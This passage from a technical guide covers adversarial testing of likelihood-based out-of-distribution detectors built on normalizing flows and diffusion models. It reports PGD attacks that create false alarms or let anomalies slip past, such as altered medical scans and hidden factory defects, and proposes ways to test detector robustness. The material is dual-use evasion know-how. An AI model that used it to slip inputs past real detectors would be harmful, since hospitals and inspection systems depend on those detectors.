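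Clipping keeps every pixel within the valid range. Without it, the attack could raise a white pixel from 255 to 263, and the score might fall only because the flow has never seen such a value. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, clip their attack in this way and start it from a random point inside the budget. PGD produces fractional pixel values, so the tester should round them before the final scoring. If the budget is a whole number, rounding never takes a value outside the permitted range. It may weaken the attack, but an attacker who has to save the image as an ordinary file would get the same weaker result.

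The noise baseline, which randomly adds or subtracts the full budget at every value, goes through the same clipping and rounding.

### Results for Glow and RealNVP

Pope and colleagues ran this kind of attack on models trained only on clean images. They tested Glow on CIFAR-10 and LSUN bedroom photographs, and RealNVP on LSUN bedrooms and CelebA's celebrity faces. They report averages in bits per dimension, so higher numbers mean lower scores.

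For Glow on CIFAR-10, the average was 3.4 on clean images. It rose to 6.3 at a budget of 1, 14 at a budget of 2, 320 at a budget of 4 and 2.0 million at a budget of 8.

Even the first of these increases, from 3.4 to 6.3, is about twenty times the gap between RealNVP and Glow on clean images. It amounts to 2.9 bits for each of an image's 3,072 values, or about 8,900 bits per image, although the attack changed no value by more than one grey level out of 255.

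A model that assigned equal probability to all possible images would give every image exactly 8 bits per dimension. At a budget of 2, Glow's average is 14, so it assigns these almost unchanged photographs a far lower likelihood, on average, than the uniform model would.

Glow's average loss also grows much faster with the budget than a linear flow allows. In a linear flow, doubling the budget can at most quadruple the loss, because no part of the loss grows faster than the square of the change. Glow's average loss grows by a factor of 3.7 between budgets 1 and 2, which a linear flow could match, but it grows thirtyfold between 2 and 4 and more than 6,000-fold between 4 and 8. If the whole loss at budget 8 came from the latent term, an image with the average score would map to a noise point about 92,000 from the centre of the Gaussian, whereas normal images should lie about 55 from it.

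On LSUN bedrooms, Glow's average rose from 2.4 to 27.0 at a budget of 8 and levelled off near 36. An alarm based on these scores would still fail completely, but the values are far below the 2.0 million reached on CIFAR-10. Trained Glow models therefore don't all show such an extreme increase at this budget.

RealNVP's scores fell less than Glow's did on CIFAR-10. After 50 steps at a budget of 8, its average rose from 2.9 to 24.9 on CelebA and from 2.7 to 19.8 on LSUN bedrooms. Uniform noise with the same limit raised it to 5.8 and 4.8, increases about an eighth as large as the attack's.

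### Replications and newer flows

Xia, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Scale Architectures Matter*, repeated the attack on Glow and RealNVP and extended it to other flows. They were interested in image compression, where a low score means a large file. They used ten steps of PGD at budgets of 1, 2 and 3. On CIFAR-10 they obtained these averages, in bits per dimension:

| Model | Clean | Noise, budget 3 | PGD, budget 1 | PGD, budget 2 | PGD, budget 3 |
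|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | 3.39 | 5.11 | 6.6 | 14.12 | 25.31 |
| RealNVP | 3.53 | 4.87 | 6.82 | 7.47 | 8.14 |
| Flow++ | 3.21 | 5.02 | 6.69 | 9.83 | 10.99 |
| Residual Flow | 3.12 | 4.99 | 5.62 | 7.02 | 8.12 |

For Glow, the figures at budgets 1 and 2 almost match the 6.3 and 14 that Pope and colleagues found. In all four models, PGD with a budget of one grey level lowered the scores more than random noise with a budget of three. Residual Flow is the most informative addition because it uses invertible residual blocks instead of coupling layers, and its scores still fell substantially. The Flow++ result is less certain because Xia and colleagues trained that model with a much smaller batch size than the original and stopped before it converged.

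Glow did worse on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers cropped from street photographs. Its average rose from 2.12 on clean images to 25.46 at a budget of 2 and 60.71 at a budget of 3. RealNVP reached only 7.89 at a budget of 3 on the same data.

Auto-weighted PGD, a variant by Xia and colleagues, was a stronger attack than plain PGD in these experiments. It is designed for multi-scale flows such as Glow and RealNVP, in which some of the latent values leave the network early and contribute their own part of the score. Xia and colleagues found that plain PGD could keep raising the loss from one part without raising the loss from the others much. At every step, their variant gives more weight to the parts whose loss has just risen most. With ten steps, it took Glow on CIFAR-10 to 7.62, 17.54 and 28.27 at the three budgets. A test of a multi-scale flow should include auto-weighted PGD, or at least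 try a few fixed weightings of the parts.

Flows also detect factory defects, usually by modelling features from a pretrained image network instead of pixels. Cao, Lin and Chen (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model*, attacked two such detectors, CFlow and FastFlow, on photographs of toothbrushes. With a budget of 2/255, or two grey levels, the AUROC fell to 0 for both, from 85.3% for CFlow and 94.7% for FastFlow. An AUROC of 0 means that every defective toothbrush scored as more normal than every sound one. But the attack made normal images look defective and defective images look normal at the same time, so the result doesn't show how many false alarms would come from lowering the scores of normal images alone. Azizmalayeri and colleagues avoid this problem by also plotting results for attacks on only the in-distribution images.

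*Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching* (2025) reports a more reassuring result. Its detector uses flow matching, a newer way to train a continuous map between data and noise. The paper reports "a notable degree of robustness" when PGD was used to make normal samples look anomalous. However, the test used synthetic data drawn from mixtures of Gaussians, and the detector relies on its own anomaly score, not the exact log-likelihood. There appears to be no published attack that lowers the scores of normal images under TarFlow or other transformer-based flows.

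### How the test can mislead

RealNVP's scores were still falling when Pope and colleagues stopped the attack at 50 steps, so the figures of 24.9 and 19.8 only show what it had reached by then. A longer run would have lowered the scores further. They also ran attacks of 32 and 40 steps, but they don't state the step size, so a reader can't work out how much the attack could have changed a pixel.

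When an attack stops lowering a score, it has reached its own limit, but a different attack may lower the score further. At budgets of 1 and 2, the ten-step attack on Glow by Xia and colleagues lowered scores about as much as the longer attacks by Pope and colleagues, which might suggest that ten steps were enough to find nearly the lowest scores. Auto-weighted PGD then found lower scores in the same number of steps.

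Averages can mislead in the opposite direction. Pope and colleagues show a picture of a frog whose figure rises from 1.6 to 150 bits per dimension under an attack for which the average is 2.0 million. The frog's likelihood score has fallen sharply, yet its figure of 150 is less than 1/13,000 of the average. If 9,999 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images stood at 150 and the last one at 20 billion, the average would still be about 2.0 million, so the average is almost no guide to a typical image.

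Some of the extreme values may not be stable. Pope and colleagues report unstable evaluations at budgets of 8 and above, with values as high as $10^{16}$. They discuss this instability in connection with the random dequantization noise and the LU decomposition, which factors the matrices Glow uses to mix its channels. A single value of $10^{16}$ among 10,000 images would raise the average far above 2.0 million, so two runs of the same attack could give very different averages. The figure of 2.0 million is best read as a sign that the computation broke down for at least some images. The collapse at budgets of 1 and 2 is much better evidence, because those budgets are below the range where Pope and colleagues report instability and a second group has reproduced the collapse.

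One possible cause is that a flow can become numerically non-invertible. *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks* (Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues, 2020) points out that the change-of-variables formula may then no longer apply. For the lowering test, it is enough to identify the affected results. The tester can score each attacked image again with new noise and in 64-bit arithmetic, and list separately the images whose scores change greatly.

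Failed computations can also affect the alarm. An overflow can produce "not a number" instead of a score. In standard floating-point arithmetic, such a value never counts as below the threshold, so a simple alarm would not go off. Dropping these images from the results would hide the problem, so the tester should count them and check how the deployed alarm handles them.

### What to report

The most useful number is the share of normal images that fall below the threshold, which Pope and colleagues don't report. An image triggers the alarm whether it lands just below the threshold or a million bits below it. Studies should also report the median score, which extreme values hardly affect, and a high and a low percentile to show the spread. Xia and colleagues plot the whole distribution of scores and observe that auto-weighted PGD shifts all of it instead of pushing a few images to extremes.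 That suggests that most images would cross a reasonable threshold, although they don't set one.

A complete result might read like this invented example: "At a threshold that flags 1% of clean images, 200 steps of PGD with a budget of 2 and a step size of 0.5 make the alarm flag 96% of normal images. Random noise of the same size makes it flag 7%." It would also include the number of test images, random starts and noise draws, and the share of images flagged with many more steps, even if only for a subset.

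The attack's result has to be compared with the effect of noise alone. If the alarm flags 90% of images with added noise, it is too sensitive for ordinary use, because a camera that gets slightly grainier in poor light might also set it off. If it flags 7% of images with added noise and 96% of attacked images, it may work well for years as long as nobody attacks it.

### What false alarms do

Suppose a hospital checks 1,000 scans a day with a threshold that flags 1% of normal ones, so the staff review about ten false alarms. An attacker who can alter a tenth of the scans, and gets every altered scan flagged, raises this to about 109 a day. An alarm for a scan that is truly out-of-distribution is then one among 110 instead of one among eleven. Once the staff stop taking the alarms seriously, the attacker can submit an abnormal scan without having to raise its score.

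The hospital could loosen the threshold until the altered scans pass. An alarm built on Glow might then have to accept images at 14 bits per dimension or higher, including many of the inputs it is meant to stop.

A universal perturbation can also work on a deep flow. Xia and colleagues attacked an integer discrete flow, which maps whole numbers to whole numbers and is used for compression. They computed an attack on one randomly chosen image, added the same change to the other test images, and repeated this twenty times. At a budget of 1, the shared change lowered the model's compression ratio on CIFAR-10 from 2.41 to 1.53, while attacks tailored to each image lowered it to 1.39. In bits per dimension, clean images scored roughly 3.3, images with the shared change 5.2, and images with tailored changes 5.8, so the shared change had about three quarters of the effect of the tailored ones.

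False alarms can do harm in an automatic system even when there are no staff to tire of them. Chen and colleagues give the example of a car that checks each image for unfamiliar content before classifying it. A small change to the image of a real stop sign makes the detector reject it as unfamiliar, so the car doesn't take the correct action.

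## Testing how far the scores of out-of-distribution inputs can be raised

A raising attack starts from an input that sets off the alarm and searches for a small change that raises its score enough to avoid detection. The test resembles the one for false alarms, but the tester must choose the starting inputs more carefully and check that they are still abnormal after the attack.

1. Fix the threshold on clean validation images.
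2. Score a set of out-of-distribution inputs and keep those that the alarm flags.
3. Run PGD on each of them with the log-likelihood as the objective, so that every step tries to climb.
4. Stop when the score, averaged over several draws of dequantization noise, is slightly above the threshold, or when the steps run out.
5. Round to whole pixel values, score again with new noise, and look at the result.
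6. Smooth the same starting inputs within the same budget, and compare how many pass after smoothing with how many pass after the attack.

An attacker has no reason to raise the score further than step 4 requires, and doing so can get the input flagged, since a two-sided test also flags scores that are too high. The tester should still let some runs continue to the last step to see how high an attacker could raise the score.

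Step 6 replaces the noise baseline with smoothing. Random noise makes most images less likely, so almost any attack meant to raise scores would beat it. Smoothing tends to raise scores and requires no gradient. To keep it within the budget, the tester can blur the image and then limit the change in each pixel value to $\epsilon$.

### Where to start

Noise images are easy to make and easy to tell apart from normal photographs, but they are about as far from normal data as an image can be, and attackers seldom want to submit them.

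Images from another dataset are more like the inputs an alarm might receive. Some datasets score higher than the training data without any attack, so the alarm already misses them. Step 2 excludes these images from the attack's success rate, and the tester should report their number separately.

The most realistic starting point for the attack is a real anomaly that the detector is meant to catch, such as a scan showing a rare disease or a picture of a part with a hairline crack. Such examples are scarce, and the attack may raise the score by removing the anomaly from the image. If it smooths the crack away, accepting the image is correct, although this may still serve an attacker who wants to hide a defective part. Someone who knows what the anomaly looks like therefore has to check whether it is still visible in the attacked images.

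### A noise image against Glow

Pope and colleagues started from a noise image, with every pixel value drawn uniformly between 0 and 255, and ran 100 steps of PGD against the Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. With a budget of 8, the image went from 11 to 4.2 bits per dimension but still looked like noise.

The paper describes scores at this budget as "on-par with values obtained by in-distribution samples". Clean CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.4 bits per dimension, so the attacked image was still 0.8 worse than average, or about 2,460 bits over its 3,072 values.

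Whether the noise image would get past an alarm depends on how widely the scores of clean photographs vary, which Pope and colleagues don't report. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg, 2024) reports standard deviations between 0.42 and 0.49 bits per dimension for images generated by diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10. If Glow's scores on clean photographs followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.45, an alarm that flags 1% of them would have its threshold near 4.45 and miss the noise image. An alarm that flags 5% would have its threshold near 4.14 and just catch it. "On-par" is therefore defensible if it means getting past an alarm that flags very few clean photographs, but not if it means scoring like a typical one.

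From noise, no attacker could have done much better. The probabilities of all possible images add up to one, so a model can give at most $2^{bD}$ of them a score of $b$ bits per dimension or better. Each of these lies within the budget of at most $(2\epsilon+1)^D$ starting images, out of $256^D$ in total. The share of noise images from which an attack can reach $b$ is therefore at most

$$2^{D\,(b + \log_2(2\epsilon+1) - 8)}.$$

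For a budget of 8, the exponent is negative whenever $b$ is below $8 - \log_2 17 \approx 3.91$. At most about $2^{-1574}$ of noise images could reach 3.4. This bound holds for every correctly normalized model and every attack that ends in whole pixel values. Glow's 4.2 is within 0.3 bits of the 3.91 threshold.

At budgets of 1, 2 and 4, the limits are about 6.4, 5.7 and 4.8 bits per dimension, so almost no noise image could pass an alarm with a threshold of 4.45, however fragile the model is. Reaching 3.4 bits per dimension requires a budget of at least 12. A tester who attacks only noise at a small budget could easily mistake this limit for robustness. A smooth photograph from another dataset is a much easier starting point, because its score may already be close to the threshold.

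The evidence from Pope and colleagues is also thin. They show individual images for Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 and on LSUN bedrooms, but don't report an average over many starting images or the share of images that would pass a threshold. They conclude that Glow and RealNVP are extremely sensitive to both kinds of attack, but they show results for raising scores only for Glow.

### Changing the latent code instead of the pixels

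Because the model is invertible, an attacker can also change an image through its latent code. Every image, even one unlike any in the training data, has a latent code $z = f(x)$. The attacker can compute this code, change it to raise the score, and decode the result into an image.

The two routes lead to different images. Ben-Hamu, Puny and colleagues (2024), in *D-Flow*, work out what happens to an image when someone takes a small gradient step on its code. Let $J = \partial x/\partial z$ be the Jacobian of the decoder, and $g$ the gradient of the objective with respect to the pixels. A step on the pixels moves the image along $g$, while a step on the code moves it along

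$$JJ^\top g.$$

For the linear flow with covariance $\Sigma$, the decoder's Jacobian is $J = A$, so $JJ^\top = \Sigma$. The gradient of the score is $-\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$, and multiplying it by $JJ^\top$ gives $-(x-\mu)$. The image therefore moves straight towards the mean and loses the same fraction of its deviation along every axis. The best pixel attack removes a larger fraction along the axes with low variance.

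In the two-dimensional example with variances 1 and 0.01, the best pixel attack of length 0.3 from $(1, 0.1)$ gained 0.74 nats. A latent attack that moves the point by the same distance shrinks both coordinates by about 30% and gains 0.51 nats. The latent attack gains less for a given change in the image, but it can easily make large changes because it follows the directions in which the data vary.

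Ben-Hamu and colleagues use this property to steer image generators towards a goal while keeping the images realistic. In one example, they start from a generated picture of a bulbul, a songbird, and optimize its code until the picture matches most of the pixels of a target photograph. The intermediate pictures show other kinds of bulbul.

In a raising test, however, an attack that follows the directions in which the data vary may turn the abnormal image into a normal one, whose high score would not be an error. A limit on the latent code doesn't limit the change in the pixels, so the tester should measure how far the decoded image has moved from the original, and either reject images that moved too far or add a distance penalty to the objective.

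### Scoring with the probability flow ODE

The most detailed study of raising attacks doesn't use a flow made of separate layers. Arvinte, Cornelius and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Adversarial Robustness of Density Estimation Using the Probability Flow ODE*, attack a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into images by removing a little noise at a time. During training, the model sees images with varying amounts of added noise and learns the gradient of the log-density at every noise level. (Papers on diffusion call this gradient "the score", which is a different quantity from the log-likelihood score of an input.)

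Sampling from a diffusion model usually involves fresh randomness at every step. The probability flow ODE is an ordinary differential equation that removes the randomness but has the same distribution of images at every noise level:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = v(x,t), \qquad v(x,t) = h(x,t) - \tfrac{1}{2}g(t)^2\,\nabla_x \log p_t(x).$$

Here $t$ runs from 0 for a clean image to 1 for nearly pure noise. The functions $h$ and $g$ are fixed in advance and describe how the noise builds up, and $p_t$ is the density of images at noise level $t$. Solving the equation forwards maps an image $x_0$ to a noise point $x_1$, and solving it backwards recovers the image, so the diffusion model has become a continuous normalizing flow.

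Its log-likelihood again has a latent term and a volume term:

$$\log p(x_0) = \log p_1(x_1) + \int_0^1 \nabla\!\cdot v(x_t,t)\,dt.$$

The divergence $\nabla\!\cdot v$ is the sum of the diagonal entries of the Jacobian $\partial v/\partial x$. It is the rate at which the flow expands volume around the image, and the integral adds up this rate along the path.

Computing the divergence exactly would take a number of network evaluations proportional to $D$ at every point of the path, so Arvinte and colleagues estimate it with a random vector $r$ whose entries are each $+1$ or $-1$. The product $r^\top (\partial v/\partial x)\, r$ contains every diagonal entry once, since $r_i^2 = 1$, and every off-diagonal entry with a random sign. The off-diagonal entries average to zero, so the estimate is right on average, and computing it takes only one backward pass.

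An attacker needs the gradient of this whole calculation. Arvinte and colleagues used a fast solver with 21 steps and one fixed random vector for the attack, and an accurate solver with 1,001 steps to measure the result. The accurate solver drew a new random vector at every step, so an attack that worked only with the fixed vector would lose its gain. Even with the fast solver, one iteration took about 34 seconds and 48 GB of memory, so their maximum of 500 iterations would take nearly five hours.

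### Six ways to climb

Arvinte and colleagues tested whether an attacker could produce an image with both a high likelihood and a high complexity. They ran six attacks on a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 and measured each image's complexity as the size of its compressed PNG file divided by the number of pixel values. A ratio near 1 means that compression barely reduces the image's size.

The table gives their example images. The scores are log-likelihoods per pixel value, so a higher score means the image is more likely under the model. Pixel values run from −1 to 1.

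| Attack | What the attacker may change | Score, fast solver | Score, accurate solver | Compressed size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing (a CIFAR-10 test image) | 2.38 | 2.33 | 0.802 |
| Near-sample | Each pixel value of a test image by 0.06 | 3.77 | 3.49 | 0.783 |
| High-complexity | The same, with a reward for fine detail | 2.41 | 2.18 | 0.876 |
| Reverse integration | Each value of a test image's latent code by 0.16 | 4.67 | 6.69 | 0.400 |
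| Random region | Each pixel value of a noise image by 0.16 | 1.37 | 1.27 | 0.831 |
| Prior-only | The same, but climbing only the latent term | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.858 |
| Unrestricted | Every pixel value, within the valid range | 4.88 | 3.72 | 0.603 |

The near-sample attack has almost the same budget as the attack on Glow, since 0.06 on this scale is about 7.7 grey levels. It raised the score from 2.33 to 3.49 and made the image look smoother. If the logarithms are natural, as they usually are, the score improved from about 3.6 to 2.0 bits per dimension.

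The objective of the high-complexity attack also rewards high frequencies in the image. This attack failed to raise the score on most images. When Arvinte and colleagues increased the reward from its weakest to its strongest setting on a picture of a cat, the score fell from 3.10 to 1.96 and the compressed size rose from 0.794 to 0.857.

Reverse integration, the attack that works through the latent space, produced the highest score in the table and the simplest image. Many of its results are smooth patterns of nearly one colour, but some keep a recognizable shape, and one vehicle turned into the silhouette of a cat. Cats are one of CIFAR-10's ten classes, so a high score for a cat is reasonable.

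The 6.69 also needs careful interpretation. With natural logarithms, it is about −2.7 bits per dimension, and the probability of a stored image cannot give a negative value. The 6.69 is instead the density at a single point. An alarm that adds dequantization noise would average the density around that point and give the image a lower score.

The random region attack is the nearest equivalent to the noise attack on Glow, with a larger budget of about 20 grey levels. It never reached the average score of normal images, but the example's score of 1.27 is still a gain of at least one nat per value, since no density can average more than about 0.2 per value over noise of this kind. The counting limit doesn't explain why the attack stopped there. For this milder noise and larger budget, the limit is below 3 bits per dimension, and the example only got down to about 5.2.

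### Does this make the score robust?

Arvinte and colleagues conclude that the estimate is robust against attacks designed to produce images with both high likelihood and high complexity. None of their attacks on 20 samples produced an image that clearly had both. They suggest that the likelihood would be safe to use for adversarially robust out-of-distribution detection if it were corrected for complexity.

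An alarm that thresholds the likelihood score doesn't measure an image's complexity, so an attacker succeeds if smoothing an abnormal image gets it past the alarm. The near-sample attack shows that smoothing can raise the score considerably within a small perturbation budget.

The smoothing can also be mild. In the near-sample example, the compressed size fell only from 0.802 to 0.783, or about 0.15 bits per pixel value, while the likelihood improved by about 1.7 bits. Subtracting the compressed size from the score would leave most of that gain. The image is nearly as complex as the original and much more likely, which is close to the combination the attacks were supposed to rule out.

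Some of the attacks were also weak. Arvinte and colleagues scored seven single-colour images without optimizing anything and got values between 4.63 and 7.55. The unrestricted attack could have produced any of these images, but its search stopped at an example that scored 3.72, far below the best available score.

In Arvinte and colleagues' convergence plots, the unrestricted and reverse integration attacks didn't fully converge, and the random region attack sometimes diverged. They take this as a sign of gradient masking, where the gradient guides an attacker poorly even though higher-scoring inputs exist. A failed attack under these conditions is weak evidence of how high a better attack could raise the score. Maximizing only the latent term was more stable and worked about as well as maximizing the full score.

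The fast solver could also mislead the search. It overestimated the unrestricted example by 1.16 per value and underestimated the reverse integration example by 2.02, which reversed their order. When Arvinte and colleagues tried a cruder, first-order method that took the same amount of time, its overestimate was twice as large.

None of the six attacks started from a natural out-of-distribution image. The near-sample and reverse integration attacks began with normal CIFAR-10 photographs, which should not trigger an alarm anyway, and the random region attack began with noise. An operator needs a test that starts from flagged images, such as house numbers or medical scans, and counts how many pass after a change of a few grey levels. Cao and colleagues did start from real defects when they attacked factory-defect detectors, but they report no miss rate at a fixed threshold.

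### What the most likely images look like

Other researchers have studied the images with the highest likelihoods without attacking a particular input. Their results indicate where a raising attack is heading.

Karczewski and colleagues changed how a diffusion model generates images. Their sampler removes noise in the ordinary way down to a chosen level, then follows a deterministic equation towards the most likely clean image given the noisy one. The equation is exact only for Gaussian data, but it worked well in practice. On CIFAR-10, they compared its result with 512 ordinary samples at each of several noise levels, and none of the ordinary samples had a higher likelihood.

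The most likely images were unrealistic. Depending on how early the sampler dropped the randomness, it produced blank images, cartoons or blurs, although the training data contained no cartoons. For a model of human faces, the average negative log-likelihood fell from 1.01 bits per dimension for ordinary samples to −4.01 for these images. As with reverse integration, the negative figure is based on the density at a single point.

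Blurring an existing photograph has the same effect. Karczewski and colleagues blurred 192 photographs of faces at six strengths and found that the likelihood always rose, and rose more with stronger blur. Across the blurred and unblurred images, they found a 97% correlation between the log-likelihood and the amount of information in the image, measured by its PNG file size. The blurred images probably inflate this correlation, since blur changes both quantities.

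Blanking part of an image can also raise its likelihood. Ben-Hamu and colleagues set a square in the middle of a test photograph to zero, and their flow model's negative log-likelihood fell from 2.02 to 1.84 bits per dimension. For a 128 × 128 image, that raises the log-likelihood by about 8,800 bits.

An attacker can raise an image's score by blurring or blanking it, without any access to the model. These edits change many pixels by far more than 8 grey levels, so they exceed the usual limits on perturbation size. But those limits are the tester's assumption, and a real attacker only has to keep whatever part of the image matters to them.

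The tendency to assign higher likelihoods to simple images doesn't seem to be specific to one trained network. Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, trained networks to output the log-probability of an image directly. On ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, sparse images had the highest probabilities and dense textures the lowest. Two networks trained on separate sets of photographs gave nearly identical probabilities to each image. This suggests that an attack based on smoothing would transfer from a substitute model to the real one, although the two networks had the same architecture, and the probabilities might differ more between architectures.

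Guth and colleagues also found that the probability falls as the range between an image's darkest and brightest values grows, while overall brightness matters little. An attacker can therefore also try lowering the contrast without access to the model, and this edit belongs among the baselines in step 6. The photographs' scores varied widely, which makes it easier to raise an out-of-distribution input's score past the threshold, because the threshold has to be low enough to accept the most textured normal images.

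The latent code gives finer control. In a continuous flow, multiplying the code by a number slightly below one and decoding it removes detail while keeping the content of the picture. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2025), in *Devil is in the Details*, derived a condition for when this shrinking raises the likelihood of the decoded image. The condition requires that the change in the image has a non-negative component along the gradient of its log-density:

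$$\nabla_{x_0} \log p_0(x_0)^\top \,\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial x_T}\, \nabla_{x_T} \log p_T(x_T) \ge 0,$$

where $x_T$ is the code and $x_0$ the decoded image. It held for 97% of codes in a model trained on CIFAR-10 and for 100% in EDM2, a larger model trained on ImageNet. These were random codes from the Gaussian, though, and the codes of abnormal images may behave differently.

The same paper modifies the differential equation so that the finished image has a log-density chosen in advance. An attacker could use this method to give an image a score in the middle of the normal range, where a two-sided test wouldn't flag it. The paper uses the method only to control how detailed generated images are, so it is not known whether the method can keep an anomaly intact.

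### Transformer flows and flow matching

Raising attacks on the newer flows should be straightforward to build. In the notation of *STARFlow*, one layer of TarFlow, the transformer-based flow, computes

$$z_d = \frac{x_d - \mu_d(x_{<d})}{\sigma_d(x_{<d})},$$

where the layer predicts $\mu_d$ and $\sigma_d$ from the earlier parts of the image. The volume term is $-\sum_d \log \sigma_d$. In a flow with a single layer, an attacker could raise the score by moving each value closer to its prediction, or by changing earlier values so that the later predictions become more confident. Smoothing an image probably does both. A real TarFlow stacks several layers with alternating orders, so the effects are harder to separate, but gradients take care of that.

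A latent attack would be much slower than a pixel attack. According to *Bridging Stochastic Flow Maps and Boltzmann Generators with Normalizing Flows* (2026), TarFlow scores an input in one parallel pass per layer but has to decode one position after another. A pixel attack needs only the scoring direction, while a latent attack has to decode at every step and send gradients back through the whole sequence.

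That paper also points out that TarFlow's exponential scaling overflows when its argument reaches about 88, and that STARFlow avoids this with a smooth limit. An attack could push a model without such a limit into this range, so the tester should check for overflow before trusting a very high score.

Flow matching trains a network to predict the velocity that carries noise to data. Its likelihood scores are computed with the same kind of divergence integral as those of the probability flow ODE, so the attacks of Arvinte and colleagues would apply with few changes. They named flow matching as a promising target in 2023, but no one appears to have published an attack that raises the likelihood scores of a flow-matching model or a transformer flow.

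*DRIFT* (2026), the closest recent attack, aims to make robots fail their tasks rather than raise likelihood scores. It places a printed patch in the scene to attack robot controllers that use flow matching to turn camera images into movements. Disturbing the velocity at the first of ten denoising steps was more effective than attacking several steps at once, and it took about a tenth of the computation of an attack on the full path. Attacking only the first step may not work on likelihood scores, because they depend on the divergence along the whole path, but it would take little computation to try first.

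*FlowGuard* uses flow matching to detect attempts to copy an intrusion detection model. An attacker could try to raise the scores of the queries used for copying until they go undetected. The queries would also have to remain useful for copying, so a test of this defense should measure how good a copy the attacker gets from the undetected queries.

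## Finding the causes of unstable scores in a trained flow

At a budget of 8, the attack by Pope and colleagues raised Glow's average to 2.0 million bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 but only to 27.0 on LSUN bedrooms. Both models have the same design, so a tester has to look for the cause in the trained model. The map may stretch some directions very strongly, its layers may compound one another's effects, or the computer's arithmetic may fail. More than one of these can happen at once, and each needs its own check.

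### Splitting the change in the score

The simplest check is to record the latent term and the volume term separately before and after the attack, using the same dequantization noise both times. The score is the sum of the two terms, so their changes add up to the total change in the score.

The gradient that PGD follows splits in the same way. Write $J$ for the Jacobian $\partial f/\partial x$ and $z$ for the latent point $f(x)$. With a standard Gaussian as the noise,

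$$\nabla_x \log p(x) = -J^\top z + \nabla_x \log\left|\det J\right|.$$

The latent part, $-J^\top z$, is large if $J$ strongly stretches a direction that leads away from the centre of the Gaussian. The volume part is large if the amount of stretching changes quickly between nearby points, and it is zero in a linear flow. Each part can be computed with one backward pass through its term.

Pope and colleagues report only the total score. Their figure of 2.0 million more likely comes from the latent term, because a latent point far from the centre could account for all of it. The volume term could produce that figure only if the map shrank every direction by an average factor of $2^{2{,}000{,}000}$.

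### Why training rewards stretching

Suppose the data have a standard deviation of $s$ along some direction, and the flow multiplies distances in that direction by $\sigma$. Apart from a constant, the direction's average contribution to the score is

$$\log \sigma - \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2 s^2.$$

The volume term, $\log\sigma$, increases with the stretch factor $\sigma$, while the latent term penalizes stretching. Their sum is largest at $\sigma = 1/s$, where $s$ is the spread of the data along a given direction. If the data vary by only 0.01 along a direction, the best map stretches it a hundredfold. A linear flow is therefore most vulnerable along the direction of least variance.

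The reward also grows with the number of input dimensions, $D$. Nalisnick and colleagues show that if the map never magnifies a small change by more than a factor $L$, the volume term is at most $D \log L$. They copied the two coordinates of a toy dataset of two crescents to make datasets of up to 100 dimensions, and trained a RealNVP-type flow on them. As they added copies, the volume term rose and the latent term fell.

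*On the Robustness of Normalizing Flows for Inverse Problems in Imaging* (Hong, Park and Chun, 2022) shows that the reward has no limit in the extreme case where a single affine coupling layer can predict a value exactly. The layer can then subtract the prediction and multiply the remainder, which is zero, by any factor. The latent penalty doesn't change, but the logarithm of the factor rises as the factor grows, so the training loss can fall without limit.

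On images, dequantization noise puts a brake on this. It adds a variance of 1/12 to every direction, in squared grey levels, so a linear flow fitted to the noisy images never stretches by more than $\sqrt{12} \approx 3.46$ latent units per grey level. An attack with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $\epsilon$ has a length of at most $\epsilon\sqrt{D}$, and a typical latent point lies $\sqrt{D}$ from the centre. The average loss of a linear flow is therefore at most

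$$\frac{\sqrt{12}\,\epsilon + 6\epsilon^2}{\log 2}$$

bits per dimension. Glow's average losses on CIFAR-10 stay within this limit at small budgets and far exceed it at large ones:

| Budget | Limit for a linear flow (bits per dimension) | Glow's average loss (bits per dimension) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 45 | 10.6 |
| 4 | 158 | 317 |
| 8 | 594 | 2.0 million |

Any flow learns to stretch directions in which the data varies little. This stretching could account for the whole drop in likelihood at perturbation budgets of 1 and 2, but not at 4 and 8. At those larger budgets, either Glow must stretch far more than a linear fit would somewhere within the budget, or its numerical computation must have failed.

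### Inspecting the singular values of the Jacobian

The singular values $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_D$ of $J$ are the factors by which the map stretches $D$ perpendicular directions around an image, and the volume term is the sum of their logarithms. In a linear flow, $\sigma_i = 1/\sqrt{\lambda_i}$, where the $\lambda_i$ are the variances of the fitted Gaussian.

That sum can be zero even when a map stretches some directions a lot. The map $(x_1, x_2) \mapsto (x_1,\, x_2 + 10x_1)$ leaves volume unchanged, but its singular values are about 10.1 and 0.099. A coupling layer that only shifts values can likewise stretch some directions while leaving volume unchanged. This matters for Glow because Nalisnick and colleagues found that its released code scales values by a sigmoid, which is always below 1, instead of an exponential. Its coupling layers can therefore only shrink volume, but their shifts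 can still stretch individual directions.

Behrmann and colleagues obtain the singular values by computing the gradient of each network output, stacking the gradients into the Jacobian $J$ and decomposing it with standard software. For a CIFAR-10 image this takes 3,072 backward passes, which is practical for a few dozen images. To find only the largest value, the tester can repeatedly multiply a random vector by $J$ and then $J^\top$, which turns it towards the direction that $J$ stretches most.

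Comparing the latent points of an image and a slightly noisy copy takes less computation but can miss the problem. If one singular value is 1,000 and the other 3,071 are 1, random steps are stretched by a root-mean-square factor of only about 18.

Counting the directions that the map stretches strongly also helps. In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) use the Jacobian of the reverse map, from noise to image, whose singular values are $1/\sigma_i$. They count the singular values above a threshold to estimate the number of directions in which the modelled data can vary around a given image. The remaining directions are the ones that the map from image to noise stretches most. No single threshold worked well on all their datasets, so they estimated the number of directions separately from the nearest neighbours of training images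 and chose the threshold that made the two estimates agree.

With these values in hand, the tester can compute how far the attack moved the latent point per unit of pixel change:

$$\frac{\|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\|}{\|\delta\|}.$$

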